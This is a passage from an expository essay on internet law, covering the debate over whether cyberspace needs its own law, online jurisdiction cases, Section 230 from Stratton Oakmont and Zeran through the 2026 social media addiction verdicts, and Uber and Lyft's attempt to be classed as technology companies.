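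On notice, Goldsmith argues that a website owner should not escape liability for foreseeable harm that a cheap precaution would prevent, just as a factory can't escape another state's pollution law by saying that it did not know which way the wind would blow. Precautions were still crude in the 1990s. In December 1995, Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over pornographic discussion groups, and the company blocked the groups worldwide because it couldn't block them in Germany alone. The separatists cited this as proof that one country's law spills over into others. Goldsmith replies that CompuServe then began looking for a filter that would work only in Germany, and that uncontrolled online activity has spillovers too.

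He does accept much of the case for self-government where the law supplies default rules, which the parties to a contract can change. Two companies can choose Texas law and private arbitration for an online sale. They can't contract out of mandatory rules that protect other people, because those people never agreed to the contract. This is his best point about liability, since victims of libel, copyright infringement and many other wrongs may have no relationship with the website.

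He claims only that national regulation is feasible and legitimate as a matter of jurisdiction, not that any particular rule is wise. His remedy for wrongdoers who are out of reach requires legislatures to pressure intermediaries. Congress had already done the opposite for much online speech in Section 230, the part of the 1996 Act that shields internet companies from many claims over what their users post. An American victim could therefore have a sound claim against an anonymous user with no money but no claim against the company that hosted the post.

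### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, doubted that cyberspace deserved to be a legal subject. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) told a conference on the law of cyberspace that a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school had been proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many cases concern people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but Easterbrook argued that a student who read all of the kicking cases would still understand tort law poorly. The student would do better to study torts in general, with a few horse cases among the examples.

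He also thought lawyers were bad at predicting technology. He admitted that he knew little about computer networks and that what he knew would soon be out of date. He therefore wanted lawmakers to develop sound general rules for intellectual property and then apply them to computers. But those general rules were still unsettled. Courts could not say clearly when a researcher might photocopy an article, so publishers charged libraries high subscription prices to make up for copying. The *Journal of Financial Economics* charged the investment bank Goldman Sachs and a law school the same $750 a year, and Chicago's law school had just canceled its subscription.

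His first preference was to do almost nothing and let people make their own arrangements. He also proposed three ways to help them bargain. Congress could clarify authors' rights over electronic distribution. Where it was unclear who held a right, he preferred to give it to authors, because an author who wants free distribution can easily permit it, whereas thousands of readers can't easily sell the right back. Governments could create firmer property rights in domain names, perhaps selling them at auction. Engineers could agree on a protocol under which each file carried its own copying terms and computers negotiated permission and payment automatically.

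De Conca (2025), in *The Law of the European Horse*, objects that these proposals require the knowledge that the judge said lawyers lacked. Somebody has to understand how the internet changes copying before deciding which rights need clarifying. This is a fair criticism of the copying protocol, which was a detailed technical forecast, but it doesn't weaken the judge's point about teaching. A bigger limitation for liability is that his proposals depend on bargaining, and people harmed by an accident or a libel usually had no chance to bargain with the person responsible.

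General rules can also change a great deal as judges apply them. Later in 1996, Easterbrook wrote the opinion in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which held that software buyers were bound by license terms they could read only after opening the box, as long as they could return the product. *Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) calls the case a watershed that led to terms binding people who click "accept" on a website or merely use the site.

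### Lessig's answer

Lawrence Lessig, who had been in the audience, accepted the judge's test that a course should illuminate the whole of law. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) argues that cyberspace passes this test because it shows that law is only one of several things that control behavior. Lessig lists four. Law works through the threat of punishment, social norms through the threat of disapproval, and markets through prices. The fourth is architecture, the physical or technical features of a place. A wall keeps people from looking into a house, and a highway can keep two neighborhoods apart. Online, the architecture is code, the hardware and software that determine what users can do.

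One of his examples is pornography. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell. A 1990s website couldn't, so the same rule was much harder to follow online. Privacy has the opposite problem. Shoppers would notice a store employee who followed them around with a notebook, but a website could record visitors' every click without their knowledge. In each case a legislature can change the legal rule or try to get the code changed, for example by requiring a way to prove a user's age.

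Lessig is also replying to the separatists, who had treated anonymity and the absence of borders as permanent facts about the internet. He argues that "Cyberspace has no nature", only a design that companies or governments can alter. Some versions of it can be regulated, even if others cannot.

Easterbrook and Lessig were partly answering different questions. Easterbrook wanted to know how lawyers should learn the law and how much lawmakers should adjust it for computers. Lessig wanted to know what controls people's behavior and who gets to decide. Someone can believe that code regulates and still think that a student should take torts before cyberlaw. The two also agreed more than their tone suggests. A file that enforces its own copying terms, for example, is a form of regulation by code. Easterbrook saw it as a way to make bargaining easier, and Lessig would also have asked whose values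 the designers had built in.

Murray (2013), in *Looking Back at the Law of the Horse*, complains that Lessig never rebutted Easterbrook's lecture and merely pleaded "special circumstances". This is partly true, since Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* expressly declines to defend other specialized fields. But Lessig did draw a general lesson, which is what Easterbrook had asked for. His claim that this lesson could be learned only from cyberspace is weaker, because walls and highways illustrate the same four constraints.

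Sommer argues in *Against Cyberlaw* that a technology can transform the law without becoming a field of law, a distinction both men tended to blur. The steam engine may have been responsible for much of late nineteenth-century tort and employment law, yet nobody studied "steam law". Tort law isn't the law of the automobile, even though the car accident is its standard case. He argues that technology affects law mainly through social practices, which seldom divide along technological lines. On this view, the railroad cases are evidence that a new machine can change who pays for accidents, but not that it needs a separate legal system.

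### What the courts did

Courts soon had to decide where people could sue over websites. Zippo, a Pennsylvania maker of cigarette lighters, sued a California internet news service called Zippo Dot Com for using its name. Under the Constitution, a Pennsylvania court could hear the case only if the defendant had deliberately done business there. The scholar Martin Redish argued in 1998 that this test made no sense online, but Hughes notes that courts ignored that conclusion.

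In *Zippo Manufacturing v. Zippo Dot Com* (1997), a federal court reasoned that a website that only displayed information would not expose its owner to a suit in Pennsylvania, while a site through which the owner did business with residents would. For sites in between, the answer depended on how interactive and commercial they were. The defendant had sold passwords to about 3,000 Pennsylvanians, so it had to defend itself there. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) reports that some courts adopted this approach and others struck a different balance. Both groups kept the existing test for jurisdiction but disagreed about how to apply it to websites.

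The French Yahoo case tested the argument about power. French law prohibits trade in Nazi goods, and two French groups sued Yahoo because people in France could see such items on its American auction site. Yahoo said it could not identify its French visitors. The Paris judge appointed three technical experts, who estimated that Yahoo could recognize about 70% of them from their network addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked users to state their nationality. In November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo three months to block French access to the items or pay 100,000 francs a day.

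In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions altogether, though it denied that the French order was the reason. It also asked American courts to declare the order unenforceable and won at first, but in 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the case in what Calo calls a "complex, splintered" opinion. The experts' estimate supports both Goldsmith's prediction about filters and Lessig's point that a government can push a company to change its code. But the separatists were right about spillovers, because Americans also lost access to auctions that were legal in the United States.

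*Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002) concerned a more traditional injury. In October 2000 the American magazine *Barron's* published an article about Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman. He sued its owner, Dow Jones, for libel in Victoria, Australia. Dow Jones argued that it had published the online version in New Jersey, where its servers were. If the court had agreed, American law, which protects publishers much more, would probably have governed the case.

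The High Court of Australia held that a libel happens where someone downloads and reads it. Gutnick lived and had his reputation in Victoria, so he could sue there under Victorian law. Dow Jones warned that publishers would have to check every article against the laws of every country. The judges found this unrealistic, because a publisher who names a person can usually tell where that person has a reputation to lose. Justice Michael Kirby called the internet a revolutionary medium but thought a court should not rewrite defamation law for it. Dow Jones settled in 2004, paying A$180,000 in damages and A$400,000 in legal costs.

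All three courts adapted existing law to the internet and did not treat it as lawless or as a foreign country. But each defendant was a business that the plaintiff could find, and in the two foreign cases it was a large company with a great deal to lose abroad. The rulings therefore don't show that the Minnesota investor would recover anything from an anonymous operator in the Cayman Islands. Even a losing argument about jurisdiction can delay a case. Gutnick spent about two years establishing where he could sue before any court considered whether the article had libeled him.

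Everyday enforcement followed the same pattern. The Wilson Quarterly's *Law and Order in Cyberspace*, a review of a later book by Goldsmith and Tim Wu, describes attorneys general prosecuting online consumer fraud and ordinary courts hearing disputes over online contracts.

### Do robots have essential qualities?

The argument returned when scholars began to ask whether robots needed special law. Calo proposes starting from a technology's "essential qualities", the characteristics that distinguish it from earlier technologies. For the internet, these were cheap connection over any distance, shared spaces in which people could collaborate, and new ways to observe and control users. For robots, they are the ability to do physical harm as well as process data, the capacity to behave in ways nobody anticipated, and people's tendency to treat them as social beings. Soldiers, for example, have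 risked their own safety to protect military robots.

He expects robotics to be exceptional, meaning it will require systematic changes to laws or institutions. One of his examples is foreseeability, because a negligence defendant might argue that it could not have foreseen what a robot would work out for itself. That argument would not help the company whose delivery robot reversed into a pedestrian, but it would be stronger if a robot caused an unusual kind of injury.

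The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin answered in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that technologies have no essential qualities that determine how law should treat them. The legally important features of a robot depend on how people use it and on the social and economic relations around it, which change over time. Lessig had made much the same objection to the separatists. A legislature that accepted Calo's list might write rules for any machine that behaves unpredictably, while one persuaded by Balkin would look first at who deploys the machine, who profits from it and whom it puts at risk. A list of qualities can still help lawmakers notice problems early, as long as they don't assume the current design is permanent.

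Lessig has since set a stricter standard for when novelty should matter. In a 2021 passage that Atkinson and Morrison quote, he writes that courts should normally apply settled rules to new facts in an obvious way. He would allow exceptions at least where a technology has changed fundamentally and the change has severe consequences for important institutions or traditions. An injury such as a hip broken by a delivery robot does not meet this standard, because ordinary negligence law can deal with it and no institution is at stake.

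Generative AI is a harder case. Atkinson and Morrison suggest that its developers' use of copyrighted work could weaken the incentive to create, which might satisfy both conditions. They don't take a firm position on what should change, and they note that people suing AI companies have had many claims to bring under existing law. Meeting the test therefore gives courts a reason to adapt a rule, but it doesn't show that no rule applies.

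### A lost jurisdiction and many new statutes

Cyberspace never became a separate jurisdiction. In the preface to *Code v2*, Lessig (2006) recalls that when he wrote the first edition, most enthusiasts believed governments could not regulate life online. By 2006, that view had faded.

Internet-specific legislation was much more successful. California's legislature considered four internet-related bills in 1994 and 258 in its 1999–2000 session, according to Hughes. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works but limits the liability of internet companies that remove infringing material after a complaint. Another 1998 law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. In 1999 Congress gave trademark owners a claim against people who register their marks as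 domain names in bad faith, a step toward the property rights Easterbrook had wanted.

Atkinson and Morrison treat such statutes as evidence that the internet differed in kind from the physical world. Two of their four examples, on computer fraud and electronic privacy, date from 1986, a decade before Easterbrook's lecture, so they can't show that later events proved him wrong. The later statutes do show that legislators thought some existing rules fit the internet badly. But most of them amend or supplement ordinary copyright, trademark and contract law, which would have been pointless if that law had not applied online. Under the federal E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because it is electronic, a rule meant to keep courts from treating the internet as special.

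A small part of the separatists' plan survives in the domain name system. Johnson and Post wanted a global authority to settle disputes over names. Since 1999, anyone who registers a ".com" address has had to accept private arbitration of certain trademark complaints, wherever the parties live. The arbitrators can cancel a registration or transfer it to the complainant, but can't award damages. Either side can still go to a national court.

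## Section 230 and the liability of online platforms

In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which removed much of American internet companies' liability for what other people post. It did so after a New York judge applied ordinary libel law to an online service and produced a rule that discouraged companies from removing offensive messages.

### Two cases under the old rules

Under defamation law, a business's liability for spreading someone else's false statement depends on its role. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter is a publisher and is liable for it much as the letter's author is, because an editor reads the letters before they go to press. A bookstore or newsstand is a distributor and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the statement, since a bookseller can't read every book in the shop.

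In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the Southern District of New York, a federal trial court, had to decide which of these roles applied to an online service. CompuServe gave subscribers access to thousands of information sources, including *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. The newsletter had called a competitor a "new start-up scam", and the competitor sued. CompuServe did not employ the newsletter's writers and had no chance to read an issue before it went online.

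The judge, Peter Leisure, described the service as "an electronic, for-profit library". He wrote that companies like CompuServe were at the forefront of a revolution in information, but he applied the bookseller's standard. CompuServe had no reason to know about the statements, so it won without a trial. In *The CompuServe Case*, Godwin (1992) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and remarked in passing that its logic did not extend to Prodigy, a rival service that did not let users post freely.

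Three years later, in October 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board accused a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud in a stock offering and called it a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". The firm sued Prodigy for libel. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. It used software to screen messages for offensive language and let board leaders delete posts.

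In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995) held that Prodigy was a publisher because it controlled the content of its bulletin boards. Prodigy objected that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. It also argued from novelty that the court should not decide questions affecting a "developing communications medium" without a full record. Ain replied that Prodigy had not explained what further facts the court needed. He thought most bulletin boards should be treated like bookstores, but that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to control content and had to accept the consequences.

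Under the ruling, a service that deleted some offensive posts faced more liability than one that deleted none. Ain saw the problem and suggested that customers might pay enough for a moderated service to cover the added risk. That was optimistic, because every message the moderators missed added to the risk.

Stratton dropped its suit after Prodigy apologized, according to headlines the Digital Media Law Project lists. In 1999 the brokerage's founder, Jordan Belfort, and its president, Daniel Porush, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The libel suit had therefore led Prodigy to apologize for a warning that would have helped investors.

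Ain's decision did not bind other courts, and judges might have corrected it without help from Congress. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court held that Prodigy was not the publisher of abusive messages that an impostor had sent in a teenager's name. The court relied on the common law, not the new statute. But its ruling came more than four years after Ain's and applied only in New York.

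### What Congress enacted

U.S. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed a faster remedy. It became Section 230 of the Communications Act on February 8, 1996, less than nine months after Ain's ruling.

Section 230, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, begins with findings about a new medium. Congress called interactive computer services "an extraordinary advance" in access to information and found that they had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". It declared a policy of keeping the market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Congress thus used a claim of legal novelty as a reason for legislation. The finding about growth supports immunity less than it appears to, because the industry had flourished while ordinary libel law still applied to it.

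Section 230 provides two protections. The first bars anyone from treating a provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, so it protects a person who forwards an email as well as a large company. The second protects providers and users who remove material in good faith because they consider it obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. This reverses the incentive created by Ain's ruling.

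The first protection does not cover content that a company helps to make, because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. This definition also matters to the dispute over whether Section 230 covers what an AI system writes. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress added exceptions for certain sex trafficking claims and prosecutions.

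Section 230's immunity is enacted law: the statute provides that "No cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state or local law. A court can fill a real gap in the law by extending an old duty, as New York's highest court did when it made Buick answerable to drivers. But when Congress has granted immunity from a claim, the court must dismiss it even if it thinks the victim deserves to win. Only Congress can change that result, unless the court reads the immunity more narrowly.

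### Kenneth Zeran's telephone

On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the home phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran used that number for his business and couldn't change it. He called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction.

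More advertisements appeared over the next few days. By April 30 Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. An Oklahoma City radio announcer then read the first advertisement on the air and urged listeners to call, which led to many death threats. Zeran sued the radio station and later AOL, alleging that AOL had been slow to remove the posts and had failed to screen out new ones. He never sued the person who wrote the posts, and he said AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify that person.

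Zeran argued that Section 230 prohibited courts from treating AOL as a publisher, but that AOL was a distributor and he had told it about the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument for a unanimous federal appeals court. He reasoned that in defamation law, everyone who helps to communicate a statement publishes it, and distributors are publishers held to a more lenient standard of liability. Once AOL received a complaint, it had to decide whether to keep or withdraw the post, which is a publisher's decision.

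Wilkinson also argued that under liability after notice, a service would tend to delete anything that drew a complaint, true or false, because it would risk a lawsuit by leaving a post up but not by taking it down. People could silence a critic just by claiming defamation. Services would also stop looking for harmful posts, because whatever they found would count as knowledge.

Zeran invoked a presumption that Congress keeps common law rules unless it clearly speaks to the issue. Wilkinson answered that Congress had spoken clearly by using the word "publisher". He added that Section 230 addressed an international problem, and quoted the Supreme Court's description of the internet as a "wholly new medium of worldwide human communication". The internet's novelty thus supported a broad reading of the immunity, although Wilkinson relied mainly on the statute's wording.

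Relevant law already existed when the calls to Zeran began. Section 230 had not yet been enacted, and *Cubby* suggested that a service could be liable for posts it knew about. Congress removed that basis for liability by enacting Section 230 about ten weeks before Zeran sued AOL. Wilkinson held that the immunity applied even though the posts predated it, because nobody has a vested right in a lawsuit they have not yet filed.

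Critics have attacked the decision ever since. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, an early critique, argues that Wilkinson found a broad free speech purpose in a provision Congress wrote to encourage screening. Justice Clarence Thomas made a more textual argument in 2020, in an opinion accompanying the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*. He noted that another part of the same 1996 Act punished people who knowingly displayed indecent material to children, so Congress knew how to write rules based on knowledge and did not object to them in principle.

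The ruling that Congress wanted to overturn also supports the critics. Ain had concluded that Prodigy was "a publisher rather than a distributor", as reprinted in Computer underground Digest's *Volume 7 : Issue 44* (1995). A legislator who had just read that sentence would probably have understood the two words as alternatives. A leading treatise supported Wilkinson's reading, so the statute can be read either way, and his argument about incentives is more persuasive than his argument about the word "publisher". Other courts generally followed him, and a House committee endorsed his decision in 2002.

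The table shows who could be liable for the same defamatory words before and after these changes.

| Defendant | Before Section 230 | After *Zeran* |
|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote them | Liable | Liable |
| An online service that does not moderate | Liable if it knew or had reason to know | Immune |
| An online service that moderates | Liable as a publisher, under *Stratton Oakmont* | Immune |
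| A newspaper that prints them on paper | Liable as a publisher | Liable as a publisher |

Zeran might have lost even without Section 230. A different appeals court rejected his case against the radio station in 2000 because he could not show that the broadcast had damaged his reputation, since the callers who hated "Ken" did not know who he was.

### Narrower readings

Courts dismissed many claims under the *Zeran* approach, but some judges began to look more closely at what the company itself had done. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Before users could search, the site made them state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, along with their preferences for a roommate. Fair housing groups sued, arguing that a landlord could not lawfully ask such questions.

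In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court in California held that the site had helped develop users' answers to its questions by requiring them and using them to filter listings. The site therefore had no immunity for that part of its service, but it kept its immunity for an open comment box where users wrote whatever they liked. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that Congress had not meant to create "a lawless no-man's-land on the Internet". He also rejected the premise of the 1996 findings, writing that the internet was "no longer a fragile new means of communication".

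Roommates.com lost its immunity but eventually won the case under ordinary law. In 2012 the same court held that fair housing law did not apply to the choice of a roommate.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) involved a feature that Snap had designed. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road after reaching 123 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Their parents alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for going faster than 100 miles an hour, and that Snap had negligently encouraged such speeding.

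The appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the suit, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product. Snap could have met its alleged duty by removing the filter, without monitoring anyone's messages. The claim would have been the same even if the young man had never sent the picture. The court did not decide whether Snap had been negligent.

Recommendation algorithms are harder to classify because a company designs them but other people create the posts they display. The Supreme Court agreed to consider them in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student who died in the 2015 Paris attacks, argued that YouTube had aided the Islamic State by recommending its videos. The Court decided the case on the same day as *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which it ruled that very similar allegations did not amount to aiding a terrorist attack. It declined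 to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez* because the family appeared to have little or no valid claim even without Section 230 immunity.

A year later, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) gave victims much more room to sue platforms. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting a choking "Blackout Challenge" she had seen in a video TikTok recommended. The Supreme Court had recently indicated, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect.

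The ruling is appealing because it stops a company from claiming its feed as its own speech to fight state regulation, then disowning that speech when sued over a child's death. But Section 230 forbids courts to treat online services as publishers of other people's material, and choosing material is part of publishing, as when a newspaper expresses itself through the letters it prints. If choosing posts forfeits the immunity, little of it remains. The statute's definitions also mention software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Another appeals court took a broader view of the immunity in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a case about Facebook's algorithms and the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Because the courts disagree, a family's chances may depend on where it sues.

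### The Los Angeles verdict

Plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits now use a version of the argument from *Lemmon*. Young people, school districts and governments allege that social media companies built their apps to encourage compulsive use. They object to features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user scrolls. The plaintiffs argue that they are suing over the companies' own design choices rather than over what users post.

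In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge handling the California state cases, agreed with the companies that their platforms were not products and rejected the strict product liability claims. She let the negligence claims continue.

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026).

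During the trial, the companies repeatedly objected that her evidence strayed into content that Section 230 protects. YouTube also argued that it was not a social media platform (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, and YouTube filed its own on July 13.

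The companies have a serious argument on appeal. An endless feed would not be addictive without posts to look at, so a jury may find it hard to separate the harm caused by scrolling from the harm caused by the posts. The Speed Filter was an easier case because the danger came from the driving, regardless of what the picture showed. The plaintiffs can answer that a design can encourage compulsive use even if every post is harmless, and that a company can switch off autoplay without removing any posts. Causation is a separate difficulty, and Meta maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

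No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict in these test cases. In July, a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other three companies had settled with him (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). The next trial involved two young women, aged 16 and 18, who said they had started using YouTube as early as age three. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with the second of them during jury selection (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2 (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*, 2026).

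The $6 million award is trivial to Meta, which brought in about that much revenue every sixteen minutes in 2025, or $201 billion over the year. The risk to Meta is losing the same argument thousands of times. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety* (2026). The deal ended a federal trial that had begun the previous week. It also requires safety features, including a cap on teenagers' daily use, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (2026).

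The states had also accused Meta of deceiving the public, a kind of claim that can avoid Section 230 because a company's statements about its product are its own speech. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, Claims Journal reports. Meta said it would appeal.

### The case for the immunity

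Defenders of Section 230 start with the imbalance that Wilkinson described. Suppose a post earns a service one cent in advertising, someone complains about it, and the complaint carries a one in 10,000 chance of a lawsuit costing $50,000. Keeping the post has an expected cost of $5, or 500 times what it earns. The service will delete the post even if it is true and important. The author and readers lose much more than a cent, but the service does not bear that loss.

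Copyright law offers some evidence of how liability based on notice works, because Section 230 does not cover it and internet companies can lose their protection from copyright liability if they ignore a valid takedown notice. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a large sample of these notices, most of them sent by automated systems looking for copied files, and found that nearly a third were questionable. Defamation complaints would probably be harder to assess, since a moderator can compare two songs but can't easily find out whether a restaurant gave someone food poisoning.

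The immunity also lets services moderate without increasing their liability, and it protects small sites from legal costs that a large company could absorb. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, has estimated that getting a case dismissed early costs $15,000 to $80,000 and that one that reaches the exchange of evidence can cost more than $500,000. A volunteer-run forum could win such a case and still have to close. Repealing Section 230 might therefore strengthen Meta and Google, which can afford lawyers and moderators that new competitors can't.

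Anupam Chander argues in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that lenient American rules on liability and copyright gave the country's internet firms an advantage over rivals in Europe and Asia. The timing is consistent with his argument, but the United States also had more venture capital and a huge market with one main language. In a 2017 study funded by the internet industry, the consultancy NERA predicted that weaker protections for internet companies would cost the country 425,000 jobs. That forecast depends on assumptions about how companies would respond.

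### The case against it

Critics reply that Section 230 protects companies that know about serious harm and do nothing. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent strangers to his home and workplace for sex. Herrick alleged that more than a thousand men responded and that Grindr did not act on about a hundred complaints. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case in 2019. Unlike many victims, Herrick knew who was responsible, but only Grindr could quickly stop the profiles from reaching new people.

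Economists often favor placing liability on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost, which in a case like Herrick's is likely to be the platform. *Zeran* gives platforms little legal reason to take even inexpensive precautions. It treats a service with careful moderators the same as one that ignores every complaint, an odd result for a provision whose heading refers to a "Good Samaritan". Early dismissal also keeps victims from seeing internal records that might show what the company knew.

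Congress wanted to protect a developing medium, and some of the companies it protected are now among the largest in the world. This has weakened the argument that platforms need immunity to grow. Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes propose in *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017) that a platform should keep its immunity only if it takes reasonable steps against unlawful uses that seriously harm other people. Platforms that ignored such uses could be held liable, but platforms would not have to prevent every one. However, judges usually need evidence to decide what was reasonable, so a small site would lose the cheap early dismissal that makes the immunity valuable to it.

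Both sides tend to exaggerate how complete the protection is. David Ardia's 2010 study of court decisions found that more than a third of the claims survived a Section 230 defense, and that courts took nearly a year on average to rule on the defense. Court decisions don't show how many people never sued because a lawyer told them about the immunity. The harm Section 230 has caused and the speech it has saved are also hard to measure, because the law took effect across the whole country at once and left no state without it for comparison.

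The 2018 sex trafficking amendment is the nearest thing to an experiment in narrowing Section 230. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of Congress passing the bill, saying it could not risk its other services over what some users might post. Many of those advertisements were lawful. Yet the Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the amendment's new criminal offense only once and that nobody had yet won damages under its new civil provision. Federal agents had seized Backpage, the site Congress most wanted to stop, five days before the amendment took effect, using older criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked.

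## Uber and Lyft's claim to be technology companies

Section 230 separates the company that runs an online service from the people who supply its content. Uber and Lyft tried to draw a similar line for car rides, saying that they supplied only software and that independent drivers supplied the transportation. Uber began in San Francisco in 2010 with an app for ordering limousines. In 2012 Lyft and Sidecar launched apps that let people sell rides in their own cars, and Uber soon followed with UberX.

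### What depended on the label

Cities licensed taxis and often limited their number, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licensed limousines and shuttles. A company that only made software needed neither license.

It also avoided the cost of commercial insurance. According to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, a private car in California needed $15,000 of coverage for injuring one person and $30,000 for injuring several, while a small commercial passenger vehicle needed $750,000. Personal policies also commonly excluded accidents while the driver was carrying passengers for money, so an injured person might have found that no policy covered the accident.

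After a crash or an assault, the label affected whether the victim could sue the company for what the driver had done. An employer's liability under *respondeat superior* doesn't normally cover the acts of independent contractors. Lyft's terms of service disclaimed all responsibility for its drivers' conduct.

The drivers had a lot at stake. In *Cotter v. Lyft, Inc*, the federal judge Chhabria (2015) listed what California gives employees and mostly denies to contractors, including a minimum wage, overtime, workers' compensation, unemployment insurance and reimbursement of work expenses. Drivers spend a lot on fuel and repairs, so reimbursement alone could be worth thousands of dollars a year to someone who drives for a living.

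### A new category in California

In October 2010 the CPUC ordered Uber, then called UberCab, to stop operating as an unlicensed passenger carrier. San Francisco also complained that the name advertised a taxi service. The company dropped "Cab" from its name but kept operating. Lyft and Sidecar received similar orders in August 2012. That November the CPUC fined all three companies $20,000 each. In 2013 it reached settlements that let them operate while it wrote new rules.

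Uber argued that the CPUC had no authority over it. It cited federal communications law, a state statute protecting internet-based services, and a case in which eBay had escaped liability under state law. It also compared itself to Google, which had not become an electric utility by making an app that displayed people's electricity use. In its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), the CPUC answered that Google had taken no money from those customers, whereas Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed on the rest. The CPUC added that Uber did essentially the same job as a limousine company's dispatch office, and that arranging a ride through a smartphone did not change the nature of the service.

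Lyft and Sidecar said their passengers' payments were voluntary donations. The commission rejected this argument too, relying on a 1965 decision about a skating rink that had proposed to drive its customers there. Under that reasoning, even free transportation counts as paid if it brings the business more customers.

Existing law therefore covered the companies, but the commission accepted that they did not quite match its idea of a taxi or a limousine. On September 19, 2013, it created the "transportation network company", a type of licensed carrier that uses an app to connect passengers with drivers in their personal cars. Each company had to get a permit, run criminal background checks on its drivers, provide driver training and carry $1 million of insurance per incident. Drivers did not need their own permits, and the rules did not limit the number of cars.

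This outcome was acceptable to Uber, which had welcomed the draft rules in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) and said that its main business could continue unchanged. According to socalTECH (2013), Los Angeles and other cities were less happy because they regulated taxis and thought they should decide whether the new services could operate.

The rules still left gaps. On December 31, 2013, a driver who was waiting for a ride request on Uber's app hit and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu in San Francisco. Uber denied responsibility because he was neither carrying a passenger nor on his way to one. Her family sued, and Uber settled in 2015 for an undisclosed sum. In 2014 California passed a law requiring insurance from the moment a driver opens the app, though the required coverage is much lower until the driver accepts a ride.

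### A square peg and two round holes

Drivers sued Uber and Lyft in 2013, saying they were employees. On March 11, 2015, two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco refused to decide the question without a jury.

Uber first argued that its drivers did no work for it, because they were customers buying leads from a technology company. Chen (2015), in *O'Connor et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, called this "fatally flawed". He wrote that the same reasoning would make Yellow Cab a technology company because it dispatches taxis by radio, and John Deere one because it builds lawn mowers with robots. Uber set the fares, chose the drivers and made money only when they completed rides. It had also trademarked the slogan "Everyone's Private Driver". Chhabria thought Lyft's version of the argument was "not a serious one".

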